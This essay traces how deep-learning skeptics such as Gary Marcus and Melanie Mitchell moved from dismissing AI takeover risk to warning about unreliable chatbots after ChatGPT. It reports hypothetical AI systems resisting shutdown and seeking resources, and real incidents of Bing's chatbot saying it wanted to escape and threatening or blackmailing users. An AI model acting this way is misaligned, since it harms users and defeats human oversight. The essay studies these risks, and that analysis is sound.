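# How critics of deep learning went from playing down AI risk to warning about unreliable AI

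## Who were the deep-learning skeptics, and what did they think was wrong with neural networks?

Deep learning is the method behind most current artificial intelligence. Engineers train a neural network with many layers on large amounts of data, and the network learns to recognise faces, translate sentences or carry on a conversation without anyone writing out the rules. The deep-learning skeptics were researchers who accepted that the method worked for many tasks but thought it would not produce understanding or general intelligence by itself.

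Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several deep-learning skeptics argued that neural networks were too brittle and narrow to make a machine takeover a near-term concern. Afterwards some of the same people, especially the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, warned that these brittle systems had become dangerous because so many people were using them and trusting their output. Whether the two positions are consistent depends on what the skeptics thought was wrong with neural networks.

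### The people

Marcus came to neural networks through research on how children learn language. In the early 1990s, he and the psychologist Steven Pinker studied at MIT how children learn the English past tense and why they sometimes say "breaked". Some researchers had built small neural networks that formed past tenses without an explicit rule for adding "-ed". In a podcast interview, Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), Marcus recalled that these networks were roughly right but did not generalise as children do. When deep learning took off around 2012, he thought he saw the same flaw and wrote about it in *The New Yorker*. He has since published books, started companies and testified before the US Senate. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who works on common-sense reasoning, wrote *Rebooting AI* (2019) with him.

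Melanie Mitchell is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who studies abstraction and analogy. Grady Booch is a software engineer who worked at IBM for many years and helped create the Unified Modeling Language, a standard notation for designing software. Oren Etzioni is a computer scientist and was the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, which built its own deep-learning systems.

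These five were never an organised group with a common programme, and they differed in how much they expected from neural networks. Marcus left by far the fullest record, so much of the evidence about how the skeptics' views developed is about him, and the others did not necessarily share his opinions.

Yann LeCun is harder to classify. He is a pioneer of deep learning and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for that work. His doubts are about large language models, the networks behind chatbots, which learn from text. LeCun thinks machines learn too little about the physical world from text, and he proposes a different kind of neural network that learns to predict how the world behaves. He agrees with Marcus about language models but disagrees with him about almost everything else in deep learning.

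### How a network learns

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. The science magazine Nautilus describes each neuron as turning many numbers into a single number and passing the result to units in the next layer. Suppose an engineer wants a network that sorts photographs by whether they contain an animal. The network takes in the brightness of every pixel and outputs a number, which should be near 1 for "animal" and near 0 for "no animal". The connections between units start with random strengths, so the output is worthless at first. The engineer feeds in a photograph with a known answer, and a training program calculates how far off the output was and which small change to each connection would have brought it closer. The program makes those changes and goes on to the next photograph. After many thousands of rounds, the outputs mostly match the labels, and the engineer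 tests the network on photographs not used in training.

Training strengthens the network's reliance on any pattern in the pixels that goes along with the label, because using that pattern reduces the error. The pattern could be fur and legs or something the engineer never noticed, since nothing in this procedure specifies what an animal is.

A large language model learns in much the same way, except that its task is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage. The passage already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label anything, and the training text can include a large share of the internet. To produce text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the end and runs the model again. After this initial training, developers train the model further to follow instructions and answer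 questions, but it still produces text one token at a time.

### The blurred backgrounds

Mitchell's 2019 book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, describes a graduate student who trained a network to recognize whether photos contained animals. The network seemed to succeed, but the student found that it was classifying pictures with blurry backgrounds as animal pictures, according to *Fears about robot overlords are (perhaps) premature*, The Christian Science Monitor's 2019 review of the book. Nature photographers focus on the animal and let the background blur, so blur predicted the label and the network learned to rely on it. Such a network is liable to miss a dog in front of a sharply focused brick wall and to label a soft-focus photo of a vase as an animal picture. Researchers call this brittleness, the tendency to fail on inputs that differ only slightly from the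 training data.

The student was very probably Will Landecker, whose doctoral thesis Mitchell supervised. *Interpretable Machine Learning and Sparse Coding for Computer Vision* (Landecker, 2014) used 1,200 photographs, half of which contained an animal, and the network classified about 78% of the test pictures correctly. To find out how, Landecker traced each answer backwards. The method divides the final score among the units that fed into it, then divides each unit's share among the units below, and so on down to the individual pixels. The credit fell on the animal in some photographs but mostly on the background in others, and an inspection of the collection revealed the difference in focus.

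The thesis is more complicated than the anecdote. Background pixels decided only some of the network's answers, and Landecker inferred the role of blur by looking over the photographs. Sharpening the backgrounds and running the network again would have given stronger evidence. The network was HMAX, an older design that imitates the visual cortex, rather than a deep network in the modern sense. HMAX processes images mostly with fixed edge detectors and fragments copied from the training pictures, and only its last step learns from the labels.

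A related experiment gives some idea of how often this happens. In *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks*, Landecker, Thomure and colleagues (2013) trained the same kind of network to tell chairs from dalmatians, and it reached 94% accuracy. Judging by eye, they found that it had classified 5 of 60 test pictures correctly while relying more on the background than on the chair or dog, which the accuracy score could not show.

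Modern deep networks have the same weakness. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, called it shortcut learning and argued that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of it. One of their examples is a network that recognises cows by the grass they usually stand on. Newer systems still have the problem. *CounterFactual Retrieval for Evidence-Aware Individual Animal Identification* (2026) examined models that match photographs of individual animals, and found that models with similar test scores could be relying on the animal itself or on cues outside it. With ordinary training, shortcuts drove the results on seven of the photograph collections. That number fell to three when training made the heaviest use of pictures with the background masked out. On some of the improved collections, though, the models stopped relying on the shortcut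 but were still not very good at recognising the animal.

### From brittleness to a lack of understanding

The skeptics' reading of such cases rests on the intuition that a person who knows what an animal is does not need a blurred background to spot one. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) added another kind of error to the argument. Engineers can cause a network to misclassify an image by changing it in ways that people cannot see or would ignore. She concluded from mistakes so unlike human ones that the networks did not understand their data, "at least not in the human sense". She left open whether more layers and more data would fix the problem or whether something more fundamental was missing, and said researchers were divided on this.

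Marcus was surer that something was missing, and his evidence came from a simple experiment. He told Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path* that, in work published in 1998, he had trained small networks to copy numbers written in binary, using only even numbers for training. The networks then copied even numbers that weren't in the training data, but they failed every time on odd numbers. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so a network could score perfectly in training by always making the last digit 0, and nothing pushed it to learn to copy that digit. Given 1011, it would tend to produce 1010.

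Marcus thinks neural networks are good at interpolation, which means handling new cases close to their training examples, but weak at extrapolation, which means applying a rule to cases unlike those examples. Babies appear to be able to extrapolate. In an experiment he published in 1999, as he described it to Carnegie Council, infants listened for two minutes to made-up sentences with a pattern such as "la la ta". They then noticed when new sentences broke the pattern, even though the syllables had also changed. Marcus wants AI to combine neural networks with the older approach of programming explicit symbols and rules, so that machines can represent rules directly.

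One reason to be cautious about inferring a lack of understanding from brittleness is that nobody has a settled test for understanding. In 2018 Mitchell and two colleagues gathered thirty researchers from AI, psychology, philosophy and other fields to discuss the matter. *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (Mitchell, 2020) reported that they all shared the intuition that AI systems lacked humanlike understanding, but found the term ill-defined. They settled for listing things that tend to accompany understanding in people and animals, including a basic grasp of how objects behave, models of cause and effect, and the ability to think about one's own thinking.

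Geirhos and colleagues also point to similar shortcuts in education and animal psychology, and suggest that all learning systems may be prone to them. A student who passes an exam by memorising old papers has taken a shortcut, but we do not conclude from this that students cannot understand physics. Likewise, the blurred backgrounds show that one network had not acquired one concept, not that no network ever will. Marcus's copying experiment is limited in the same way, as it used networks with a single layer of units between input and output. He believes that the lesson carries over to today's far larger networks, which is the disputed part of his case. The dispute matters less for practical worries about reliability, because a system can do well on its tests for reasons its makers have not noticed, and then fail when those reasons no longer apply.

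### Why fluent text can be false

The best-known failure of language models is hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or invented. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), from OpenAI, describes how the researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, a member of their team. The chatbot gave three different titles, all of them wrong.

A language model trained to predict plausible text can still produce false statements, because its training text isn't labeled true or false. It learns only from examples of how people write. Large models seldom make spelling mistakes, since spelling follows regular patterns, but no pattern determines the title of a particular dissertation. OpenAI compares this to training a network to predict pets' birthdays from their photographs, which would fail however good the algorithm was, because the photographs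 don't contain the dates. A language model asked for a title it can't infer still computes probabilities for the next word, and the most probable words are ones that sound like a dissertation title.

Further training could teach a model to admit ignorance. OpenAI attributes much of models' persistent guessing to the way developers grade them. Most tests count only correct answers. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is always the better strategy. If a wrong answer instead lost a point, a guess with probability *p* of being right would be worth *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average, and a model would do better to abstain whenever *p* was below one half. On one test of factual questions, two OpenAI models answered nearly the same share correctly, 24% and 22%. The first almost never declined to answer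 and was wrong 75% of the time, while the second declined about half the questions and was wrong 26% of the time.

Marcus draws a harsher conclusion. He told Hoffmann that you can't stop a language model from hallucinating by telling it not to, because it has no real representation of the things its words refer to. OpenAI, which sells such models and so benefits if the problem can be fixed, says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. The two test results support OpenAI on the narrow point that developers can greatly reduce errors without a new kind of machine, but the improved model still got a quarter of the questions wrong.

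### Three kinds of danger

Arguments about whether AI is dangerous often conflate risks that have little in common. Takeover risk is the risk that a highly capable AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe. For example, a system that manages power grids might block its operators' attempts to shut it down and cut off electricity to whole countries. Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use AI to deceive, defraud or attack, as when a swindler imitates a daughter's voice to get money from her parents. Unreliability risk is the risk that systems people trust or give power to cause harm by making errors. Marcus gave Carnegie Council an example from a trial of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI language model, as a suicide-prevention counsellor. When a user asked whether to kill themselves, the model answered, "I think you should."

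The flaw that the skeptics saw in neural networks affects these dangers differently. A network that fails whenever a situation differs from its training data seems unlikely to outwit humanity, but the same failures make it a bad counsellor. The flaw matters much less for misuse, because a swindler who sends out a million messages can succeed even if most of them fail.

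## What had these critics said about AI danger before ChatGPT?

Between 2013 and 2019, the skeptics discussed whether people should fear AI in essays, talks and interviews. Much of what they said was reassuring, and they based part of that reassurance on the flaws they saw in neural networks. But some had quite different reasons for staying calm, and some were already warning about machines that people trusted too much.

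### The low-risk inference

The argument that takes brittle networks as a reason for calm is the low-risk inference. The skeptics made it in essays and interviews and not as a formal proof, but its steps are roughly these:

1. An AI could take control from people only if it could handle unfamiliar situations in many different fields, including people's efforts to stop it.
2. Current AI systems are brittle, and they are also narrow, meaning that each does only a limited range of tasks.
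3. Bigger networks and more data will not fix this by themselves, and the discoveries that would fix it are probably decades away.
4. Therefore an AI takeover is a remote danger.

Most of the skeptics also advised people to stop worrying about takeover and attend to more pressing problems. That advice follows from the four steps only if we also assume that a danger decades away is not worth much work now.

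In *Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis pointed out that robots still struggled to turn doorknobs and that Teslas on Autopilot kept running into parked emergency vehicles. They compared people who feared superintelligence to people in the fourteenth century worrying about traffic accidents, when good hygiene might have helped them a lot more. In *AI's Trust Problem*, the investor Matt Turck picked out this passage as one of his favourites. David Meyer, in *Don't Believe the Hype*, summarised *Rebooting AI* as arguing that current AI lacks the scope to be either a threat or a great boon.

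The doorknob is weak evidence, because a program with access to bank accounts and power stations doesn't need hands. The comparison with the fourteenth century also allows for serious danger later, since traffic accidents now kill more than a million people a year. Marcus and Davis were arguing about priorities, and their argument leaves open whether the danger is real in the long run.

That autumn, Antonia Violante asked Marcus in *Forget the Robot Apocalypse, Focus on Building More Useful AI* which of the risks in the book worried him most. He said it was how much people emphasized "unlikely scenarios (like robots taking over the world)". In the same answer, he said he wanted them to think about how to make AI trustworthy enough for driverless cars and for robots that look after old people.

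He and Davis also addressed what would happen if AI became much more capable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had imagined a powerful machine that is told to make paper clips and doesn't stop until it has turned the whole world into them. Marcus and Davis (2019), in *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*, thought people arrived at such stories by extrapolating from today's mindless systems. In their view, a machine that only calculates correlations has no concept of harm, but one that understood time, space and causality could follow a general instruction, such as Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being.

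On this view, machines will be too stupid to take over until they are smart enough to obey a sensible rule. But a system could be very capable at some things and still not understand harm. Asimov is also an odd authority to choose, since many of his stories are about how such rules go wrong.

### Mitchell's reply to Stuart Russell

In October 2019 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published *Human Compatible*, a book about the danger of giving a superintelligent machine the wrong objective. One of his examples is a climate-control system assigned to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, which decides the solution is to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell answered him that autumn with two separate arguments in a *New York Times* essay, *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*.

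One was that generally intelligent AI, if anyone ever created it, would take "many decades, if not centuries" to develop. She gave no calculation for this estimate, which rested on her view that people who forecast superintelligence underestimate how complex human intelligence is.

Mitchell's other argument did not depend on general AI being far off. Russell's climate machine is far more intelligent than any person, yet it lacks the sense to see that people don't want to die. Mitchell doubted that such a mind was possible. In people, intelligence is bound up with emotions, desires and a sense of self, and she thought the same would be true of a generally intelligent machine. Its objectives would develop along with its other qualities as it lived in human society, rather than simply being inserted, and its common sense, values and social judgment would temper how it pursued them. She thought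 a machine without those qualities could not be generally intelligent.

She also doubted that such a machine would keep all the advantages of a computer. In 1979 her mentor, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, had asked whether a thinking computer could add fast, and answered "perhaps not". Our neurons carry out fancy calculations all the time, but we can't use them to add up a grocery bill. A thinking machine might be just as unable to use the arithmetic in its own circuits. The point is clever but limited, because a thinking machine could presumably use a calculator, as we do.

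Mitchell admitted that she could not prove that general intelligence comes with these humanlike qualities. This matters because if general intelligence brings good values with it, the problem Russell described may not exist, whereas a delay of decades would only postpone it. But common sense and social judgment don't guarantee good values, since many tyrants and swindlers have had both. At most, her argument rules out a machine that kills everyone through a silly misreading of its instructions. A machine could still understand people well but pursue other goals, or be excellent at writing software and hopeless at everything social. Mitchell would not count the second kind as generally intelligent, but it might still be dangerous.

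She concluded that without more insight into the nature of intelligence, speculation about aligning a superintelligence with human objectives would remain science fiction and could not guide policy.

### Davis against Bostrom

Five years earlier, Davis (2014) had addressed similar questions in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argued that a machine with human-level intelligence might soon far surpass us, with disastrous results. Davis praised the opening chapters as the best survey he had seen of the possible routes to such a machine, but disputed most of the rest. His objections concern what would happen if somebody built a machine as intelligent as a person, and hardly any of them depend on current AI being brittle.

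The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that works on keeping very capable AI under control, replied to Davis's review in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. MIRI called the review one of the more substantive critiques of its core assumptions, but complained that Davis had attributed stronger claims to Bostrom than Bostrom had made.

Davis and MIRI disagreed first about speed. Davis thought Bostrom was wrong to suppose that making a human-level machine faster and bigger would produce a superintelligence. Running faster only saves time, he said. If machine B is ten times as fast as machine A, then A can do anything B can if you wait ten times as long. MIRI answered that saving time is the worry. Suppose some AI scientists were no better than human ones but thought a million times faster. They would do about 115 years of work in an hour and about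 2,700 years of work in a day.

Davis is right that speed doesn't make new problems solvable, but it still matters in a conflict, because the faster side won't wait for the slower one. MIRI's figures are an upper limit, as it partly acknowledged, because if a discovery depends on a particle accelerator, even fast thinkers have to wait for it to be built.

Davis also questioned whether more intelligence brings much more power. Bostrom had compared the gap between a superintelligence and us to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis suggested it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants have far bigger brains than mice but do not rule over them. He found it incredible that a machine could easily outsmart the united efforts of eight billion people. MIRI replied that humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees despite being far from all-powerful, and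 that an AI would need only a similar advantage over us. Neither comparison settles much. Elephants don't use their bigger brains to design tools or plan campaigns, and chimpanzees didn't build humans and try to keep them under control, as people would with an AI.

Bostrom thought it would be extremely hard to give a machine good values, but Davis thought that understanding human ethics was one of AI's easier problems. Bostrom imagined a machine that was a master manipulator. Davis argued that such a machine would need a good understanding of what people consider moral, and he could not see what would then stop engineers from getting it to behave morally. He suggested choosing a group of admirable people who are dead, so that the machine can't manipulate their opinions, and telling it, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of."

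MIRI objected that a machine could understand human morality without adopting it. It added that engineers can easily tell whether a machine is getting better at vision, but progress in ethics is harder to see because people disagree about the answers and a machine with bad values may be just as powerful as one with good values. MIRI's argument is stronger, because Davis's rule works only on a machine that does what its makers tell it, and the dispute is over whether they can build one. Davis did have a good reply to the paper-clip story, which was that a machine able to outwit everybody would hardly misunderstand what its owners meant.

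Still, Davis called general AI "potentially dangerous" and proposed precautions. He wanted conventional, well-understood programs to run the power grid and nuclear weapons. He also wanted any robot that might try to preserve itself to have an off switch it couldn't block, if necessary one that set off a small grenade inside it. He had no objection to restrictions that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence, like the Asilomar guidelines biologists used to limit their own experiments on recombinant DNA. He added that such limits would not need to affect any research in the foreseeable future. The low-risk inference appears only in that comment about timing.

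### Booch's reassurance and Etzioni's survey

Booch was the most cheerful of the group. In *Don't fear superintelligent AI*, a 2016 talk at a TED event for IBM, he called the fear of an unfeeling machine that subjugates humanity "unfounded". He had been working on an engineering problem for a crewed mission to Mars. Radio signals take about 13 minutes to get there, too long for Houston to help in an emergency, so the spacecraft would have to perform mission control's functions itself. Booch wanted to build something like HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, "but without the homicidal tendencies".

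He told his audience that engineers could already build systems that converse in natural language, recognise emotions, set goals and carry out plans. He was calm because he thought people would remain in control, not because he thought AI was weak. He said that we teach such systems instead of programming them, and that in doing so we teach them our values. An AI legal assistant that learns from a body of law, for example, would also absorb the sense of mercy and justice in that law. He argued that a superintelligence could threaten humanity only if it had command of the whole world, as HAL had command of its ship, and that nobody was building such a system. He added that "we can always unplug them."

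His claim about values is hard to reconcile with what the other skeptics had found. The network with the blurred backgrounds had also learned from examples its teacher chose, but it learned something the teacher had not intended. The mercy in a body of law doesn't support his claim either, because the law also contains a good deal of cruelty. And unplugging a computer is easy only if nothing important depends on it.

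Booch also dismissed the danger of a lone attacker using AI, arguing that training it would take resources far beyond those of an individual. This overlooks that a person can copy or rent a system that somebody else has trained. He concluded that worrying now about superintelligence was "a dangerous distraction" from social questions such as what to do when the need for human labour shrinks.

Etzioni tried to answer the alarm with data. In March 2016 the main professional association for AI researchers, AAAI, sent a survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, people it had honoured for long and significant contributions to the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, he gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked only when they thought we would achieve it. Eighty (41%) replied.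 None chose the next 10 years, six (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) answered "never". Etzioni reported the results in *MIT Technology Review* as evidence that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

Russell, who was one of the 54, wrote *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* with the political scientist Allan Dafoe, protesting that Etzioni had misconstrued his answer. Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. He had then declared 25 years to be beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that people who gave a later date weren't worried. Russell and Dafoe replied that, by that logic, we should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Bostrom had asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers about the danger, and more than half of those who replied saw at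 least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity.

Dafoe and Russell were right that the survey is not evidence about risk. It is decent evidence that prominent researchers in 2016 did not expect superintelligence before about 2041, though more than half of the Fellows did not answer. In his response that November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that his article had offered unique data, but did not address the complaint about the missing question.

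### What Marcus had said in 2013 and 2014

Marcus's 2019 interviews contrast with an essay he wrote for *The New Yorker* six years earlier, *Why We Should Think About the Threat of Artificial Intelligence*. In it, he wrote that "the only real difference between enthusiasts and skeptics is a time frame" (Marcus, 2013). The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI within two decades, while Marcus thought it would take at least twice as long, mainly because machines had made so little progress in common sense. But he thought machines would probably be smarter than people at just about everything before the end of the century.

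Marcus's essay drew on a book by James Barrat, whose main argument came from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Omohundro argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine with almost any goal has reason to protect itself and gather resources, because both help it reach the goal. His example was a chess-playing robot that might also want to build a spaceship. According to 33rd Square's summary of the essay, *Artificial Intellligence* (2013), Marcus concluded that people could not simply dismiss the risk of machines outwitting them in battles over resources. In *Unknown Unknowns* (2013), Marcus also argued that people are too inclined to make light of unclear risks in the distant future.

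He took the same position in an interview with PBS's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* about robots and how soon they might match people. Asked whether we should be afraid of robots, he said he wasn't sure. He said nobody had proved that machines would stay under control, so researchers should start early on technology to keep them from causing harm.

By December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had made the danger of AI a famous subject. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t a Threat–Yet*, an essay for *The Wall Street Journal*, Marcus agreed that they had a point but thought the threat to humanity was many decades away. Electronic Design's *Maybe it is time to fear the robots* (2014) reported that he advised against panic because computers that could land aeroplanes still lacked a teenager's ability to pick up a new video game. But he also said that people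 were already giving automated systems a great deal of power, in stock markets and in cars, and had to be certain that the systems could handle it. He suggested funding program verification (proving mathematically that software does what it should) and passing laws on the use of automated systems in risky applications.

He explained the connection on the podcast *EconTalk* at about the same time, in remarks that the blog Afflictor transcribed. "I actually think we should be worried," he said. He argued that the danger grows with the autonomy people give a machine. A bug in a phone game may crash the phone, but a faulty program with access to the stock market had cost one company a hundred million dollars in a few minutes. Machines would control more and more, he said, and nobody had even a theory of how to regulate that. He also recalled that his editor at *The New Yorker* had at first advised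 him not to write about the threat, because it would sound like science fiction and hurt his reputation as a sober scientist.

The trading program Marcus cited in 2014 is a better guide to AI danger than the doorknob. It was narrow and stupid, yet it did great damage because people had connected it to something important. It shows why a system's limitations are a poor measure of how much harm it can do.

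Marcus did not start out dismissive of AI risk. In 2013 he thought a distant takeover deserved more attention, and by 2019 he thought it was getting too much. His estimate of the danger had changed less than his view of the public debate. He still expected human-level AI eventually, and he told The Economist in *Don't trust AI until we build systems that earn trust* that no physical law prevents us from building machines with minds more powerful than ours. But in the same interview he tried to reassure readers by saying that calculators are better than we are at arithmetic and had shown no interest in taking over society. Omohundro had already answered this point with his chess robot, which has no interest in power either and would seek resources only because they help it win at chess.

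### The gullibility gap

Mitchell wrote about misplaced trust in AI a year before she replied to Russell. In *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (Mitchell, 2019), which *The New York Times* first published as an essay in November 2018, she wrote that the greatest danger of AI was people relying on it too heavily and letting it act by itself without fully understanding its weaknesses. She quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who had said that the real problem with computers is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world."

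Mitchell's 2019 book has the same combination of views. The review in The Wire noted that she thought human-level AI was really far away. It also noted that she urged caution about riding in self-driving cars and that hackers could manipulate AI systems. Hofstadter was more frightened than she was. The Christian Science Monitor retold the book's opening scene, a 2014 meeting at Google where he spoke passionately of his fear that the company's ambitions would turn human beings into "relics". Mitchell thought machines would not do that as long as they lacked common sense.

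In *Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis gave the name "gullibility gap" to people's tendency to credit a machine with intelligence after seeing only a little of what it does. Marcus explained to Violante that people talk to a chatbot for a few minutes and wrongly assume it is intelligent, or watch a car drive itself on a highway and assume it will be safe on residential roads in bad weather.

This habit usually works with people. A driver who copes well on the highway can probably cope with a side street, because both require the same understanding of traffic. A brittle system may have no such understanding, so its good performance in one place is much weaker evidence of how it will perform in another. The gullibility gap therefore makes brittleness dangerous. If everyone knew how a system would fail, they wouldn't use it in the situations where it fails.

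Before the book came out, Marcus told Byron Reese, in *A Conversation with Gary Marcus*, that "if we use these techniques that we have now we are in trouble." Being right 80% of the time is good enough for recommending books, but a robot that lifts your grandfather into bed is unacceptable if it drops him one time in ten. In their *New York Times* essay, Marcus and Davis added cases that had already happened. For example, Amazon's facial recognition system compared the 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos and found 28 matches, all of them false. Marcus and Davis saw two acceptable courses, greatly restricting what current AI may do or building AI that understands the world, and wrote that "anything else would be too risky."

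In an excerpt from their book that The Economist published, Marcus and Davis asked for engineering standards with the force of law. Engineers who expect a lift to carry half a ton build it to carry five, and they add backup systems and fail-safes for unforeseen faults. AI developers mostly did none of this, and could not even guarantee that a system would work within a given tolerance. In the same passage, Marcus and Davis wanted researchers to stay far away from systems that might "spiral out of control", and to allow work on robots that design and build other robots only with extreme care and under close supervision. They saw "few risks in the current regime" but thought it foolish to assume that people could deal with anything they might invent.

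### Who dismissed what

Booch came closest to dismissing AI danger. He rejected the idea of an AI takeover outright and was not very worried about lone attackers. He wanted people to focus instead on problems such as work and education, which had nothing to do with machines making mistakes.

In a September 2017 article, Etzioni argued that AI does not threaten humanity's existence, but he also proposed government rules for how people deploy it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017), who regarded much of the alarm about AI as hysteria, praised the article.

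Mitchell dismissed superintelligence as a basis for policy, relying on an argument she could not prove. She had already made her full warning about trust by 2018, and it was about the machines of that time.

Davis dismissed Bostrom's picture of a nearly all-powerful machine, but he accepted that general AI would be dangerous and was open to stopping research before anyone built it. By 2019, he and Marcus were warning that people relied on AI that had not proved trustworthy.

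Marcus dismissed the idea that machines could soon get out of control, but he never denied that it might happen one day. In 2019 he also objected to how much attention the possibility received. He had been warning about powerful but unreliable automated systems since 2014, eight years before ChatGPT.

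## What made them start warning after ChatGPT?

On 22 November 2022, eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Marcus explained why Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, still couldn't hold a conversation. Language models could chat, but he thought their unreliability had kept them out of products like Alexa, according to Language Log's *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?* If companies kept unreliable systems away from the public as a rule, the damage from those systems would be limited.

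OpenAI released ChatGPT even though it too was unreliable, and by January 2023 more than 100 million people were using it (Murray, 2023). Over the next two months, Marcus went from criticising language models to asking governments to restrain the companies that sold them.

Marcus already had some of these fears before ChatGPT's release. In August 2022, he wrote for WIRED's list of predictions for 2023 that a chatbot would play a part in somebody's death. Meta released Galactica, a language model for science, in mid-November and withdrew it three days later. Marcus complained in *A Few Words About Bullshit* that it made up mathematics and science, which he found "kind of scary".

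### The flood of misinformation

Less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out, Marcus wrote in *AI's Jurassic Park moment* that such systems "pose a real and imminent threat to the fabric of society". He thought so because the systems make frequent errors, people can easily automate them to produce misinformation in bulk, and they cost almost nothing to run.

As an example of error, he said that a model asked why crushed porcelain is good in breast milk may answer that the porcelain helps balance the nutrients. He added an example of deliberate misinformation when he adapted the essay for Scientific American as *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*. Shawn Oakley, an independent researcher, had asked ChatGPT to write about vaccines in the style of disinformation. It produced a claim that the COVID-19 vaccine works in only about 2 people out of 100, and credited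 the figure to a nonexistent study in a leading medical journal.

Marcus compared the cost of Russian troll farms, which spent more than a million dollars a month during the 2016 American election, with that of a custom-trained language model, which was under $500,000 and falling. The comparison overstates the savings, because a troll farm also has to run fake accounts and get people to read its posts, and the price of a model doesn't cover that work.

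Unreliability matters in the porcelain example because a parent might believe the answer, but it matters much less to a propagandist. Marcus wrote that for propagandists the models' hallucinations are "not an obstacle, but a virtue", since Russian propaganda aims at volume and confusion more than at a consistent story. But a model that never made a mistake would serve a propagandist just as well if it wrote what he asked for, because he needs cheap, fluent text. The warning about propaganda therefore depends on the models' ability to produce such text, although Marcus presented it as a consequence of their unreliability.

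Marcus's best evidence in December was Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Users had posted so many answers written by ChatGPT that the site temporarily banned such answers, explaining that "the average rate of getting correct answers from ChatGPT is too low". Marcus feared that a site full of worthless code would lose its users and fail. Many of the answers were wrong, but most of the people posting them meant no harm. He had no case yet of a government using ChatGPT for propaganda, but the product was less than two weeks old. His only example of fraud was a ring of fake websites about the actress Mayim Bialik that might have been machine-written.

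Marcus proposed four remedies. Websites should remove misleading machine-written posts, the law might treat large-scale malicious misinformation as it treats libel, and platforms should check more strictly who is behind an account. The fourth was to build a new kind of AI that combines language models with databases and explicit reasoning so that it can check what is true. He had recommended something similar for years as the way to make AI intelligent, and now he also recommended it as a defence against the AI that other people had built.

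### Bing and Tay

In early February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, built with OpenAI's technology, to its search engine Bing. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, was at first in awe of it. During a two-hour conversation, the chatbot wrote that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine, that it loved Roose, and that he was "not happily married" (Fortune, 2023). Roose took back his praise in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023). Other users published conversations in which the chatbot threatened to harm or blackmail them.

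Microsoft had had similar trouble in March 2016, when it released Tay, a chatbot that posted on Twitter. Some users soon got Tay to produce racist abuse, and Microsoft took it down after 16 hours. Two days after the launch, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, wrote that the company was "deeply sorry" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). As complaints about Bing grew, Marcus recalled in *The rise and fall of Microsoft’s new Bing* that Tay had lasted 16 hours and Galactica three days, and said that time would tell how long Bing would last.

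Microsoft kept Bing running. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, the company wrote that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or draw it into a tone the designers hadn't intended, and that it had to develop the product in public because "this can't be done solely in the lab". Soon afterwards Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day. It then began loosening the limits, and Bing had 100 million daily users by the time it allowed ten questions per conversation, according to Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing*.

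Marcus later called Microsoft's decision to carry on the last straw, which moved him from research to policy. He gave his reasons that month in *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?*, an essay written with Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament. They argued that people shouldn't laugh off Bing as they had laughed off Tay, because the new chatbots were far better at fooling people and enormous numbers of people were using them. Microsoft was also racing Google, which gave both companies a reason to release products they hadn't properly tested.

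Unlike Tay, which posted its abuse publicly, Bing gave its strangest replies in long private conversations, so limiting their length was a sensible response. Only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 messages or more. But Microsoft set the limit after the public had found the problem, and Marcus objected to the delay. In *Why *is* Bing so reckless?*, he pointed out that society demands careful tests of a new drug before the public takes it. He wanted Congress to find out what had gone wrong.

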